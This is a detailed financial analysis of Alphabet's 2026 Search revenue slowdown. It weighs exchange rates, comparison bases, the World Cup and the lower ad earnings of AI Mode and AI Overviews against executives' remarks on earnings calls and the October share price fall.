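Rounded growth rates make this calculation imprecise, but revenue figures from 2024 can replace most of them. Alphabet (2025) reported Search revenue of $48,509 million for the second quarter of 2024 and $49,385 million for the third. Revenue for the first quarter of 2024 has to be estimated. Growth that rounds to 10% lies between 9.5% and 10.5%, which puts that quarter's revenue between $45.9 billion and $46.3 billion.

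| Quarter | From rounded growth rates | From revenue two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 1.10 × 1.19 = 1.309 | 30.4% to 31.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.12 × 1.17 = 1.310 | 30.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.15 × 1.12 = 1.288 | 28.3% |

The revenue figures suggest that two-year growth in Search may have fallen by up to 1.2 percentage points in the second quarter, or not at all. The Motley Fool's claim that Search "didn't slow at all" on this basis is therefore slightly too strong.

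Because 2024 was a leap year, its first quarter had 91 days, one more than the first quarter of 2026. Revenue per day grew by between 31.9% and 33.1% over the two years to the first quarter of 2026. The second quarter always has 91 days, so its two-year growth stays at 30.4%. After this correction, two-year growth fell by between 1.5 and 2.7 points from the first quarter to the second.

### Which year was unusual

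Quarter-to-quarter changes in Search revenue seem to contradict Sparks, because they suggest that growth lost momentum in 2026. Revenue rose less in the spring of 2026 than in the spring of 2025, and it rose only 0.1% between the second and third quarters, compared with 4.4% a year earlier.

The two calculations differ only in which year they use as the norm. Two-year growth stays constant from one quarter to the next when revenue rises by the same percentage as it did between those quarters two years earlier. Sparks was in effect comparing 2026 with 2024, while the quarter-to-quarter calculation compares it with 2025. The figures for all three years show how much the result depends on that choice.

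| Rise in Search revenue | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter | 4.8% to 5.7% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Second to third quarter | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The 2024 leap day makes 2025 look like the odd year out in the top row. The extra day raised revenue in the first quarter of 2024, which made the rise into the second quarter look smaller. With a 90-day first quarter, the 2024 rise would have been between 5.9% and 6.9%, close to the 2025 figure, and 2026 would be the weak year.

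In the bottom row, where leap days make no difference, 2025 was unusually strong and 2026 was weaker than either earlier year.

So the comparison base alone does not settle what happened in the second quarter.

### What exchange rates did

Alphabet reports in dollars but earns about half its revenue outside the United States. If a German retailer spends the same €1,000 on search ads two years in a row, and the euro rises from $1.05 to $1.17 between those years, Google's revenue from that retailer grows 11%, from $1,050 to $1,170.

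Alphabet removes the effect of currency changes by recalculating the current quarter's revenue at the exchange rates of the earlier period. It also leaves out gains and losses on hedges, the contracts it uses to protect itself against currency swings. It publishes the result for the whole company and for four regions, but not for Search.

By Alphabet's figures, exchange rates added $3,005 million to revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 3.3 percentage points of growth on year-earlier revenue of $89,974 million. In the second quarter they added $740 million, or 0.8 points on year-earlier revenue of $96,540 million. Most of the change came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the gain shrank from $2.5 billion to $0.8 billion. In the Asia-Pacific region, a small gain became a loss of $351 million.

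If exchange rates affected Search as much as they affected the rest of the company, its growth without them was:

first quarter: 19.1 − 3.3 = 15.8%

second quarter: 16.8 − 0.8 = 16.0%

On this estimate, Search growth excluding currency effects did not slow in the second quarter. The currency gain shrank by about 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.4-point fall in reported growth.

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Ashkenazi told investors that the currency gain would probably shrink from three points to about one in the second quarter. When an analyst asked what was behind the record number of searches, Schindler began by saying that the "strong FX tailwind" was important to keep in mind. Subtracting two points from the first quarter's 19.1% growth gives 17.1%, close to the 17.0% implied by analysts' forecasts for the second quarter, though analysts may have reached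 that number in other ways.

The currency argument is weak because it assumes that exchange rates affected Search as much as Alphabet as a whole. Currency could explain the whole easing only if its effect on Search was at least 92% as large as its effect on the company. If the effect was half as large, currency would explain about 1.3 percentage points of the easing and leave 1.1 unexplained.

The currency effect on Search was probably at least as large. Ashkenazi expected the third-quarter effect to fall mainly on Search and YouTube ads, and in April she singled out Google Services, the division that contains both, as having benefited. Alphabet's US revenue grew by 32% in the second quarter, much faster than Search grew worldwide, which suggests that Cloud's rapid growth was concentrated in the US and that advertising is the more international business. If the entire currency effect fell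 on Google Services, it would have added about 3.9 percentage points to Search growth in the first quarter and 0.9 in the second. Search growth excluding currency would then have risen from 15.2% to 15.9%.

Ad prices give this explanation mild support. Alphabet (2026) reported that paid clicks rose by 13% in both the second quarter and the first half, while cost-per-click rose by 3% in the quarter and 4% over the half. The slowdown therefore seems to have come from prices, and Alphabet lists exchange rates as a factor in cost-per-click but not in the number of clicks. However, weaker bidding by advertisers would also hold prices down.

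### One effect counted twice

Most of the currency gain disappeared because the dollar had already weakened in the spring of 2025. Exchange rates added $1,621 million, or 1.8%, to Alphabet's revenue between the first and second quarters of that year, so the comparison base for the second quarter of 2026 already included that gain. The dollar then recovered slightly in the spring of 2026, which took 0.6% off revenue between the first and second quarters.

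Applying these percentages to Search removes the apparent loss of momentum:

2025: 6.88 − 1.80 = 5.08%

2026: 4.76 + 0.58 = 5.34%

The second quarter of 2025 was a hard comparison largely because the dollar had fallen, so harder comparisons and currency are mostly the same explanation for the slowdown in the second quarter of 2026. Adding them together would count about 75% of the currency effect twice.

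The same correction changes Search's past growth rates. For the third and fourth quarters of 2025, Alphabet and Alphabet (2026) put growth excluding currency effects one percentage point below reported growth, in rounded figures. For the third quarter of 2026, AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026) gives company growth of 25% on both measures. The last column below again assumes that currency affected Search as much as it affected the whole company.

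| Quarter | Search growth as reported | Currency effect on Alphabet, in points | Estimated Search growth without currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 10% | −2.0 | about 12% |
| Q2 2025 | 11.7% | +0.6 | 11.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 14.5% | about +1 | about 14% |
| Q4 2025 | 16.7% | about +1 | about 16% |
| Q1 2026 | 19.1% | +3.3 | 15.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 16.8% | +0.8 | 16.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 12.0% | about 0 | about 12% |

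On these estimates, growth accelerated for two quarters rather than four. It rose in the second half of 2025, stayed at about 16% for three quarters and then fell. More than three points of the 19% growth that made the second quarter look slow by comparison came from changes in the dollar's value.

The table also shows that, excluding currency effects, Search growth did not speed up in the second quarter of 2025 and began to accelerate in the third, as Ashkenazi said. The fall in two-year growth came from the earlier of the two years. Estimated growth was lower in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, and adjusting for the leap day widens that gap. The fall is therefore poor evidence that Search weakened in 2026.

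### The World Cup

Ashkenazi said the World Cup had brought strong growth in advertising, "particularly in YouTube ads". Any boost to Search would have raised second-quarter growth, so the tournament cannot explain why growth eased, though it could have hidden some underlying weakness.

YouTube's ad revenue gives a rough idea of how much the World Cup helped Search. Adjusted for the company-wide currency effect, YouTube's ad revenue growth rose from about 7.4% in the first quarter to 12.1% in the second. If the World Cup caused all of that rise, it added about $460 million to YouTube's revenue. The same amount would have added just under a percentage point to Search growth, and without it that growth would have slowed by about two thirds of a point after adjusting for currency. This is a high estimate, since YouTube benefited most, according to Google, and the World Cup was probably not the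 only reason YouTube's growth sped up.

Third-quarter results are little help in checking this. *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports that YouTube's growth fell to 9%, even though almost half of the World Cup, including the final, was played in July. The drop may still reflect the end of a World Cup boost if advertisers spent heavily before and during the opening matches, or YouTube may have slowed for other reasons.

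### What the arithmetic leaves over

Currency can explain all of the easing in the second quarter if Search earns roughly the same share of its revenue abroad as the rest of Alphabet. Even if the World Cup boosted revenue, the easing left unexplained is probably no more than a percentage point. AI answers may still have reduced Google's revenue that quarter, but if so, either they slowed growth by about as much as in the previous quarter, or other improvements made up the difference.

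The third quarter is harder to explain this way. Search growth fell by 4.8 points, and the strong summer of 2025 accounts for much of that. If revenue had risen by 1.8% from the second quarter, as it did in 2024, growth would have been 13.9%. Actual growth was 12%, a shortfall of about $1.1 billion. Losing the remaining currency gain could explain about half of the shortfall. Other causes, including those Google named in October, would then account for the rest, which is roughly a point of growth, or more than $500 million in the quarter.

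The comparison becomes harder again in the fourth quarter of 2026, because Search grew 17% in the same quarter of 2025. Growth of about 10% would then keep the two-year rate at 28%.

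## The case that AI answers earn less than ordinary results

Exchange rates and harder comparisons leave at most about one percentage point, or roughly $540 million of revenue, of the second quarter's easing unexplained. AI answers could have cost Google that much, but Alphabet's results wouldn't show it because they don't report revenue from AI answers separately.

The strongest form of the argument is that a search ending in an AI answer brings in less advertising revenue than it would have on an ordinary results page, and that more searches end this way every quarter, so the loss rises and growth slows. This can happen even if AI answers earn some money and Search revenue keeps growing, as long as the loss is larger relative to revenue than it was the quarter before.

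The argument is much stronger for AI Mode than for AI Overviews. Google named lower AI Mode monetization as one cause of the third-quarter slowdown, and Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (2026) described AI Mode as growing faster than its revenue. Both were discussing the third quarter rather than the second.

### Why an AI answer could earn less

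An AI Overview leaves the usual ad positions in place but pushes everything beneath it down the page. On Alphabet's July 2025 earnings call, Ross Sandler of Barclays spoke of fewer ad impressions per results page as AI formats spread (Alphabet, 2025). AI Mode has no list of links to place ads around, so Google has had to find new positions for them, starting with the space below the answer.

When Google loses an ad position, its revenue falls by a smaller percentage than its ad clicks. Suppose three advertisers with equally good ads bid $3, $2 and $1 a click, and each winner pays the next advertiser's bid. With two positions, the upper ad gets 4 clicks per 100 searches at $2 each and the lower ad gets 2 clicks at $1 each, so Google earns $10. With only the upper position, it earns $8. Clicks fall by a third but revenue falls by only a fifth, because advertisers paid less per click for the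 lower position.

A good answer can also make clicking unnecessary. Somebody choosing a dishwasher might once have clicked on ads from four shops to compare models, and all four shops would have paid Google. If an AI answer compares the models, that person might click on only one ad, from the shop that gets the order. On Alphabet's February 2026 call, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo said that users increasingly got value from the answer rather than from links, and asked how Google could raise revenue to match. Schindler replied that queries were growing and ad matching was improving, but did not say whether people clicked less.

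The clicks that remain may be worth more to advertisers. If a shop can afford $2 a click when one visitor in twenty buys, it can afford $4 when one in ten buys because visitors have already done their research by reading the AI answer. Google could then earn as much from half the clicks, but only if rival bids push the price up to $4.

This problem is probably worse in AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions until they have nothing left to look up. An Overview still appears on a page with links and ads.

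AI Mode may also attract questions with little buying intent. Pichai said in July 2025 that it worked especially well for information-oriented queries, and people planning a history lesson or trying to understand a tax rule are seldom shopping. Many ordinary searches also have little buying intent. In April 2026, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan said Google had historically shown ads on 20% of searches. According to Alphabet's transcript, Schindler accepted the figure and saw room to raise it.

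Questions from people who don't intend to buy anything earn Google little, whether they are typed into AI Mode or ordinary search. AI Mode could therefore earn less per search than the ordinary results page because it gets more of these questions, without Google losing any revenue.

Finally, Google was still testing many of the ads in AI Mode during the second quarter, and advertisers were only partly ready for them. Schindler said in April that more than 30% of customers' Search spending went through AI Max or Performance Max, and in July he called AI Max the core building block for advertisers who want to take full part in the new AI experiences. Campaigns behind as much as 70% of spending may therefore have had limited access to AI Mode. When fewer advertisers bid, more answers appear without ads, and the ads that do appear sell for less.

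Ads inside AI Overviews were further along, though in October 2025 Google was still extending them to more countries.

### From "the same rate" to "encouraged"

Over five earnings calls, Google's executives described the monetization of the two products quite differently.

| Call | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "Approximately the same rate" | No rate given; good commercial experiences to come "over time" |
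| October 2025 | "Approximately the same rate", said twice | Ads in testing; "too early to tell" |
| February 2026 | "Very excited" about ads; no rate given | "Early stages" of experimenting; Direct Offers announced |
| April 2026 | No rate given | Direct Offers pilot and a new format for retailers in testing |
| July 2026 | "Encouraged", even with more commercial queries | Several formats in testing or deployment; no rate given |

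Each time Schindler made the "same rate" claim about AI Overviews, he was answering an analyst who wanted something more specific, and he used much the same sentence. In July 2025, Sandler asked what share of ads users click. In October, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Anmuth asked about clicks per query, conversion rates and prices, and Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked how the economics of Search compared with the cost of producing AI answers.

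He then stopped using it. In Alphabet's July 2026 call he said "we continue to be encouraged", which is weaker because it gives no standard of comparison. An executive could be encouraged if Overviews earned 90% as much as ordinary results, up from 80% a year earlier.

The old claim may no longer have been true. The comparison may also have become harder to make, since Google had put Overviews on more commercial searches and joined them to AI Mode. Or Schindler may have had no reason to repeat the claim, which he had made in 2025 only when asked, although Gawrelski's question in February gave him an opening and he didn't take it. The new wording is weak evidence that Overviews had begun to earn less. The rest of the sentence is slight evidence against this. It introduces Google's expansion of Overviews to more commercial queries with "even as", which suggests that the expansion could have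 hurt revenue but had not hurt it much.

Google never claimed the same rate for AI Mode on any of these calls. In July 2026 Schindler called the combined performance of Overviews and AI Mode "robust", but the average could look healthy even if AI Mode lagged far behind. AI Mode probably earned less per search throughout, if only because Google had not yet put many ads in it.

### What "the same rate" compares

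Schindler never said what the rate was measured against. Google may have shown Overviews to some users and hidden them from others, then compared revenue from the same kinds of queries. That would be a fair test, but the meaning of the result would still depend on whether Google counted revenue per search or per person.

Google could say it earns revenue at the same rate if either revenue per search or revenue per person is unchanged. Pichai said on the July 2025 call that Overviews led to over 10% more queries of the types that show them. Suppose 100 searches that earn $1 each become 110. Google earns $110 if revenue per search is unchanged, but still $100, or about 91 cents per search, if revenue per person is unchanged.

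Google may instead have compared the average search that shows an Overview with the average search that doesn't, which would mix together very different queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that Overviews appear on 90 factual searches that earn 2 cents each and 10 shopping searches that earn 50 cents each. The average is 6.8 cents. Google then adds Overviews to ten more shopping searches, and revenue from all twenty falls to 45 cents each. The new average is:

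(90 × 2 + 20 × 45) ÷ 110 = 9.8 cents

The average has risen by more than 40%, although every shopping search earns less than before. Looking only at the average would therefore give a misleadingly encouraging picture.

"Approximately" could also cover a loss as large as the slowdown. Before adjusting for currency, the second-quarter slowdown equaled about 2% of Search revenue. If searches with Overviews brought in half of that revenue, a rate 4% below normal would cost Google 2%, and most people would still call 96% approximately the same. But a steady shortfall of that size would not slow growth once the year-earlier figure also included it. To slow growth after that, the shortfall would have to widen or Overviews would have to spread to more searches.

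Google's phrase also doesn't specify what makes up the revenue, and fewer clicks at higher prices can produce the same total. Schindler said in July 2025 that some of Google's changes improve monetization but reduce paid clicks. After the first-quarter results, Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not disclosed click-through rates for either AI product.

The most important omission from the rate for Overviews may be what people do next. Suppose someone searches for running shoes, reads the Overview and continues in AI Mode instead of making a second ordinary search. The first search earns its usual amount, so the rate for Overviews stays the same. Any revenue lost on the second search is counted under AI Mode. As Google made it easier to move from Overviews to AI Mode, it could therefore have earned less from follow-up searches even if the rate for Overviews held steady.

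### When a lower rate reduces revenue

A lower rate in AI Mode reduces total revenue only through displacement, and another example with invented figures shows how much displacement that takes. One hundred ordinary searches earn $1 each, and people then make 20 searches in AI Mode that earn $0.50 each. If all 20 are additional, revenue rises from $100 to $110, although the average per search drops to about $0.92. If 15 of them displace ordinary searches, 85 ordinary searches remain and revenue is:

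85 × $1 + 20 × $0.50 = $95

| Ordinary searches displaced | Total searches | Revenue | Average per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | $110 | $0.92 |
| 5 | 115 | $105 | $0.91 |
| 10 | 110 | $100 | $0.91 |
| 15 | 105 | $95 | $0.90 |
| 20 | 100 | $90 | $0.90 |

In the example, Google breaks even when AI Mode displaces ten searches, or half of the 20. In general, revenue falls when the share of AI Mode searches that displace other searches is larger than AI Mode's revenue per search as a fraction of revenue per displaced search. If AI Mode earned a quarter as much per search, revenue would fall once more than a quarter of its searches displaced others. Google could therefore lose revenue even if most AI Mode searches are additional.

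Revenue also depends on which searches AI Mode displaces. Since ads appear on about one search in five, suppose 20 of the 100 ordinary searches earn $5 each and the other 80 earn nothing. If the 15 displaced searches all come from the 80, Google loses nothing on them and revenue is $110. If three of the 15 had carried ads, revenue is $95 again, and if five had, it is $85. After the third-quarter results, Shmulik asked whether AI interfaces and agents were affecting more of the searches that earn money, according to 赵's *谷歌的“大麻烦”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

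Displacement could have been large enough to explain the easing in the second quarter without most people changing their search habits much. If an ordinary search earns 12 cents and an AI Mode search earns half that, each displaced search costs Google 6 cents and each additional one brings in 6 cents. A net loss of $540 million would then require about nine billion more displaced searches than additional ones, or three a month for each of AI Mode's billion users. To explain the easing, this loss would have to come on top of any in the first quarter. The real figures could be quite different.

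### Additional searches

Google's main reply is that AI makes people search more, and the evidence for this is fairly specific for AI Overviews. If they increase the types of searches that show them by 10%, revenue per search can fall by about 9% before Google earns less from those types (1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.91). In October 2025 Pichai said the effect of AI on how much people search had become stronger, especially among younger people.

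The additional searches might still be worth less than the original ones. Pichai partly addressed this by saying that growth in both total and commercial queries had sped up in the third quarter of 2025, largely because of AI. Google did not define a commercial query or give either growth rate. Even so, his statement makes it hard to argue that Overviews seriously reduced revenue in 2025, especially since Search growth accelerated that year.

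The reply is much weaker for AI Mode, for which Google gave no comparable number. Pichai's statement in July 2026 that AI Mode was increasing total queries doesn't rule out a loss of revenue. In the table row with 15 displaced searches, total queries rise from 100 to 105 and revenue falls by 5%. His statement would be true in every row but the last.

Some reporting credited Google with a stronger claim than it made. In February, Pichai said Google had seen no evidence of cannibalization, meaning one of its products taking business from another. He was answering a question from Justin Post of Bank of America about the Gemini app, which is separate from Search. Pichai mentioned Overviews and AI Mode in his answer, but nobody had asked him whether AI Mode was displacing ordinary searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Hits $63B, Details AI Mode Ad Tests* quoted the remark and treated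 it as Google's position on AI features in Search.

### Sparse early ads and the example of YouTube Shorts

Another reply is that Google usually builds a product first and adds most of the ads later. Pichai said in July 2025 that Google would lead with the unpaid experience on new products and add commercial ones over time. In October 2026 he compared AI search with the move to mobile phones more than a decade earlier, and 赵 quoted him as saying that monetization had followed the user experience then too.

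If AI Mode follows the same course, its low early earnings are a poor guide to what it will earn once its ad formats mature. Even on this view, though, ads in AI Mode were sparse in the second quarter of 2026, which is one reason to expect a loss in that quarter. The comparison with phones is also imperfect. Small screens left less room for ads, but people still had to click on something to get most of what they wanted, whereas an AI answer can give it to them directly.

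YouTube Shorts is a more measurable precedent. Shorts, which are brief vertical videos played one after another in a feed, initially earned less than YouTube's longer videos, which carry "in-stream" ads before or during them. In October 2023, when people were watching over 70 billion Shorts a day, Schindler said the gap was starting to close, AdExchanger reported. By July 2025, Shorts earned as much per hour of viewing in the United States as in-stream video, and by that October they earned more.

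Schindler gave several reasons for this. The feed provided more opportunities for ads on average, and YouTube had developed ad formats for Shorts, better targeting, and AI tools that resized advertisers' existing material. Both the number of ads and their prices rose, particularly in developed markets. This is good evidence that Google can close a monetization gap in a popular product. Google was working on some of the same methods in AI Mode, such as new formats and better matching.

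The most helpful feature of Shorts is the break after every video, which comes about 120 times in an hour of 30-second videos. This does not carry over as easily to AI answers, which have few natural breaks. Each follow-up question brings a new answer and another chance to show an ad, but a person who came for information may stop after one answer.

Google compared Shorts with in-stream video by revenue per hour watched. That measure makes sense for entertainment because viewers who enjoy themselves stay longer, but in search, a better answer may take less time. AI Mode could earn as much per minute as the ordinary results page and still earn less for each thing someone wants to find out.

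In the United States, YouTube Shorts took 21 months to go from a narrowing gap to parity with longer videos in advertising revenue per hour watched. Until then, each hour that viewers moved from longer videos to Shorts brought in less advertising revenue on average. AI Mode had been open to the American public for only 13 months when the second quarter ended.

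## The third-quarter results as a test

The explanations for the second-quarter easing implied different third-quarter results. If a harder comparison fully explained the easing, growth should have stayed near 14%, according to the test Daniel Sparks had suggested. If Gemini was bringing in more searches and matching them with better ads, revenue should have kept pace with searches. If AI answers earned less than the searches they replaced, the number of searches could grow faster while revenue growth slowed.

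The results Alphabet reported on 28 October 2026 look most like the last of these. Search & other revenue was $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier but only $80 million more than in the second quarter. In the same quarter, according to Xinhua, Sundar Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest year-over-year rate in five years.

Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that Pichai gave no figure for that growth. Without one, outsiders can't calculate revenue per search. It fell by almost 7% if searches grew by 20% (1.12 ÷ 1.20 = 0.933), but rose slightly if they grew by 10%. The five-year comparison is also uncertain because Search has changed so much. Google now handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month, and Gadget Hacks noted that the company didn't specify in its earnings remarks whether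 image searches are counted the same way as typed ones.

Analysts had expected Search revenue of $64.85 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*. That would have been growth of 14.6%:

64.85 ÷ 56.57 = 1.146

They had therefore predicted a further slowdown of about two percentage points, but the actual slowdown was nearly five. Search revenue missed the consensus by 2.3% in October, compared with 0.2% in July.

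### Five causes

Nobody mentioned the slowdown on the July call. In October, Ehsan reported, an analyst asked why searches were growing faster but revenue was not. Philipp Schindler gave four causes and Anat Ashkenazi added a fifth. Duane Forrester (2026) went through them in order in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*.

| Cause | What the executives said | Size given |
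|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | "The single largest driver" of the slowdown from the second quarter | None |
| Asia-Pacific retailers | Some cut their advertising after the EU ended a customs exemption | None |
| Media and entertainment | Spending returned to normal after the World Cup | None |
| AI Mode | Growth in its queries "had an impact because of the lower monetization" | None |
| Harder comparison | Search growth had begun to accelerate a year earlier | About 3 points |

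The de minimis customs exemption had let low-value parcels into the EU without duty. A shop in Shenzhen that sells a €10 phone case to someone in Lyon makes less on the sale once the exemption ends, so it can't afford to pay as much for an ad click.

Ehsan quoted Ashkenazi as saying "We left about 3 points of growth versus Q3", where "left" is probably a mishearing of "lapped". She expected the effect to continue in the fourth quarter.

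Some reports gave AI Mode more weight than Schindler had. The Register's article, which Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) excerpted at length, named AI Mode as the cause of the slowdown and left out the other causes. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, more accurately called it one reason among several. Ehsan wrote that Schindler had ranked AI Mode behind other causes, but Schindler ranked only currency. He listed AI Mode last without saying it was the smallest cause.

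### How much is left for AI Mode

Alphabet's figures can be used to divide the 4.8-point fall in growth roughly between the harder comparison and other causes. In the comparison quarter, growth had risen 2.8 points, from 11.7% to 14.5%, which is presumably Ashkenazi's "about 3". If that was a one-time increase that Google could not be expected to repeat, the harder comparison accounts for 2.8 points of the fall and other causes account for the remaining 2.0.

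Forrester estimated that currency explained one to two points, and the company-wide figures support this. Alphabet's revenue grew by 24.65%, and by 25% in constant currency, which is rounded from a figure between 24.5% and 25.5%. Ashkenazi called currency a slight headwind, so it reduced growth by at most 0.85 points, after adding about 0.8 points in the second quarter. Currency's effect on growth therefore changed by between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

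That leaves 0.4 to 1.2 points, or roughly $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion, for AI Mode, the Asia-Pacific retailers and the end of the World Cup to explain together. The remainder would be larger if the harder comparison explained less than 2.8 points.

Forrester objected that "single largest driver" ranks the causes without giving their sizes. But if Schindler was right, AI Mode slowed growth by less than currency did, and so by less than 1.6 points, unless exchange rates affect Search more than the rest of Alphabet. Schindler must have left the harder comparison out of his ranking, since Ashkenazi's 3 points are more than currency could plausibly explain.

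Schindler's remark about the World Cup also implies that the tournament raised Search revenue in the second quarter, so underlying growth was a little lower than the reported 16.8%.

### What Schindler's remark implies about displacement

If AI Mode's lower earnings slowed revenue growth, some AI Mode searches must have replaced ordinary searches that would have earned more. This is an inference, since Schindler mentioned only lower monetization in his remark.

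The remark is also consistent with AI Mode displacing no ordinary searches. The analyst had asked why searches were growing faster than revenue, and additional searches that earn little would explain that on their own. Suppose 100 ordinary searches earn $100 one year. The next year, 112 ordinary searches earn $112, and people also make 10 new searches in AI Mode that earn 10 cents each. Searches have then grown by 22% and revenue by 13%. Without AI Mode, both would have grown by 12%, and revenue would have been a dollar lower.

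Schindler's wording counts against this reading. He named currency as the largest driver of "Search deceleration relative to Q2" and listed AI Mode among the other drivers. Additional searches that earn little would not slow revenue growth from one quarter to the next. Displacement is therefore the more likely explanation, though executives don't always distinguish between two growth rates when answering questions aloud.

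He also addressed displacement more directly on the call, saying that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", as quoted in the Register article. This was more specific than Pichai's claim in July that AI Mode was increasing the total number of searches, because it meant that more than half of AI Mode queries were additional. A large minority could still have been replacing ordinary searches.

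Schindler's two remarks together suggest that AI Mode earned little per search. If fewer than half of AI Mode searches displaced an ordinary search and Google still lost revenue, then by the break-even rule for displacement, an AI Mode search must have earned less than half as much as an ordinary search it displaced. If 30% did, it must have earned less than 30% as much.

This reasoning assumes that each AI Mode query replaces at most one ordinary search. In May, Schindler had told advertisers that one conversation could do the work of ten or twenty searches. Suppose that six of ten AI Mode queries are additional and the other four each replace three searches worth $1. Google loses $12 from the replaced searches, so it breaks even only if the ten queries earn an average of $1.20 each, more than an ordinary search. AI Mode could then reduce revenue even with fairly good ads.

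Whether a query is "incremental" also depends on what counts as a query. Someone who would have made one ordinary search for a tent might instead ask AI Mode one question and three follow-ups. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, three of the four are additional, even though the person never sees the ordinary results page or its ads. Most AI Mode queries could be incremental in this sense even if every conversation replaced an ordinary search.

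### Whether AI Mode also slowed the second quarter

Google reported no such effect in July. According to Search Engine Journal, it credited the quarter's growth to retail and Gemini. In October, Schindler was explaining the change between the second and third quarters. His remark implies that AI Mode held back growth more in the third quarter than in the second, but the second-quarter effect could have been either small or zero.

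However, AI Mode's earnings were already low before July. During the second quarter, Google was still testing most of the ads in AI Mode, while the number of AI Mode searches was growing very fast. Shivani Mohan, a vice president at Google, wrote on 19 May in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (2026) that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch.

The second-quarter effect can be estimated from that growth rate. Suppose AI Mode's searches doubled again in the third quarter, the net loss on each stayed the same, and together they cost Google $950 million. The $950 million is an assumption, chosen because it would slow third-quarter growth by 0.8 points, toward the upper end of the slowdown that the other causes leave unexplained.

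| Quarter of 2026 | Assumed loss | As a share of year-earlier revenue | Resulting slowdown from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $238 million | 0.5% | – |
| Second | $475 million | 0.9% | 0.4 points |
| Third | $950 million | 1.7% | 0.8 points |

On these assumptions, AI Mode slowed growth about half as much in the second quarter as in the third. An effect of 0.4 points would fit within the roughly one percentage point that currency and the World Cup do not explain.

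Different assumptions could raise or lower the estimate. If AI Mode's growth had slowed by the summer, the second-quarter loss would have been larger than estimated and closer to the third-quarter loss. If people first used AI Mode mostly for questions that never carried ads and only later for shopping, the second-quarter loss could have been close to zero. Search growth excluding currency effects also held steady at about 16% in the first two quarters, so any second-quarter loss to AI Mode was small enough for other gains to offset.

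### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, from $324.89 to $283.82. The drop erased $482 billion of market value and was the shares' largest one-day fall since the company began trading in 2004, according to Rijo (2026) in *Is AI Mode doomed?*

Headlines tied the fall to AI Mode, but investors had other bad news too. Free cash flow was negative $9.07 billion, while analysts had expected about negative $2.7 billion, according to Forrester. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital spending was 121% of Alphabet's operating cash flow. To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. The lower figure is about equal to its third-quarter Search revenue. Alphabet had also raised $12.4 billion by selling stock and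 $28.7 billion by selling notes.

Alphabet earned $2.12 a share against an expected $3.01 or so, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Much of that shortfall came from an $8.66 billion loss on its holdings in other companies, about 70 cents a share before tax, and was unrelated to search ads.

Alphabet's shares fell about 7% in July after it reported Search revenue almost exactly on forecast, and most commentators blamed spending. The larger fall in October is hard to attribute to Search because the cash figures had worsened too. Osmundson (2026), in *Google's Q3 Selloff Raises Advertiser Concerns About AI Search*, treated both AI spending and Search revenue as concerns. Forrester declined to claim that investors had sold because they rejected Google's explanation for the slowdown.

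The two concerns are connected because search ads help pay for the data centers. Cloud revenue more than doubled in the quarter, to $30.7 billion, but Search still brought in twice as much.

### Temporary causes and lasting ones

Forrester argues mainly that every cause Google named was temporary except AI Mode. Exchange rates will stop falling or companies will adjust to them, the World Cup is over, retailers will budget for the new customs rules, and the harder comparison will pass. Forrester expects AI Mode's effect to grow because Google is deliberately expanding a product that earns less per search. Forrester runs a company that measures visibility in AI answers, and disclosed this in the article because businesses have more reason to pay for such measurements if search is moving into those answers.

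Calling the other causes temporary is slightly misleading, because some of the advertising that the customs exemption supported may be gone for good. But that loss will stop lowering the growth rate after four quarters. The same would be true of AI Mode if its share of searches and its earnings per search held steady, but its share is still rising.

That rise can't continue at its early pace for long. Doubling every quarter means growing sixteenfold in a year, and AI Mode already has more than a billion monthly users. Forrester's argument is therefore most convincing for the next few quarters. He also said the gap widens only until ads inside AI answers earn as much as those on ordinary pages.

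Forrester also argued that the October results improved the evidence. Earlier arguments about AI's effect on search relied on click studies and samples of web traffic, often from firms with something to sell. Now a Google executive had named AI Mode as a cause of a slowdown in Google's own revenue figures. An executive has little reason to invent such a problem, so the remark is good evidence that AI Mode had some effect. It's much weaker evidence of the effect's size, because Google counts revenue for Search as a whole and did not publish AI Mode's share.

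Roger Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, thought the call described a future that could leave ordinary search "on the margins". AI Mode's earnings per search would matter far more in that future. Google would lose 5% of its search revenue if 10% of searches moved to a product that earned half as much per search, and 30% if 60% moved.

Marie Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, instead saw AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search becoming one product. A merged product might keep more of the ordinary page, including its ads, so its revenue might fall less than AI Mode's current earnings suggest. Displacement would also be harder to measure, because there would be no separate ordinary search for AI Mode to replace.

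Ehsan leaned toward optimism because exchange rates had slowed growth more than any other factor. If they reversed, reported growth would rise, but what AI Mode earns would not change.

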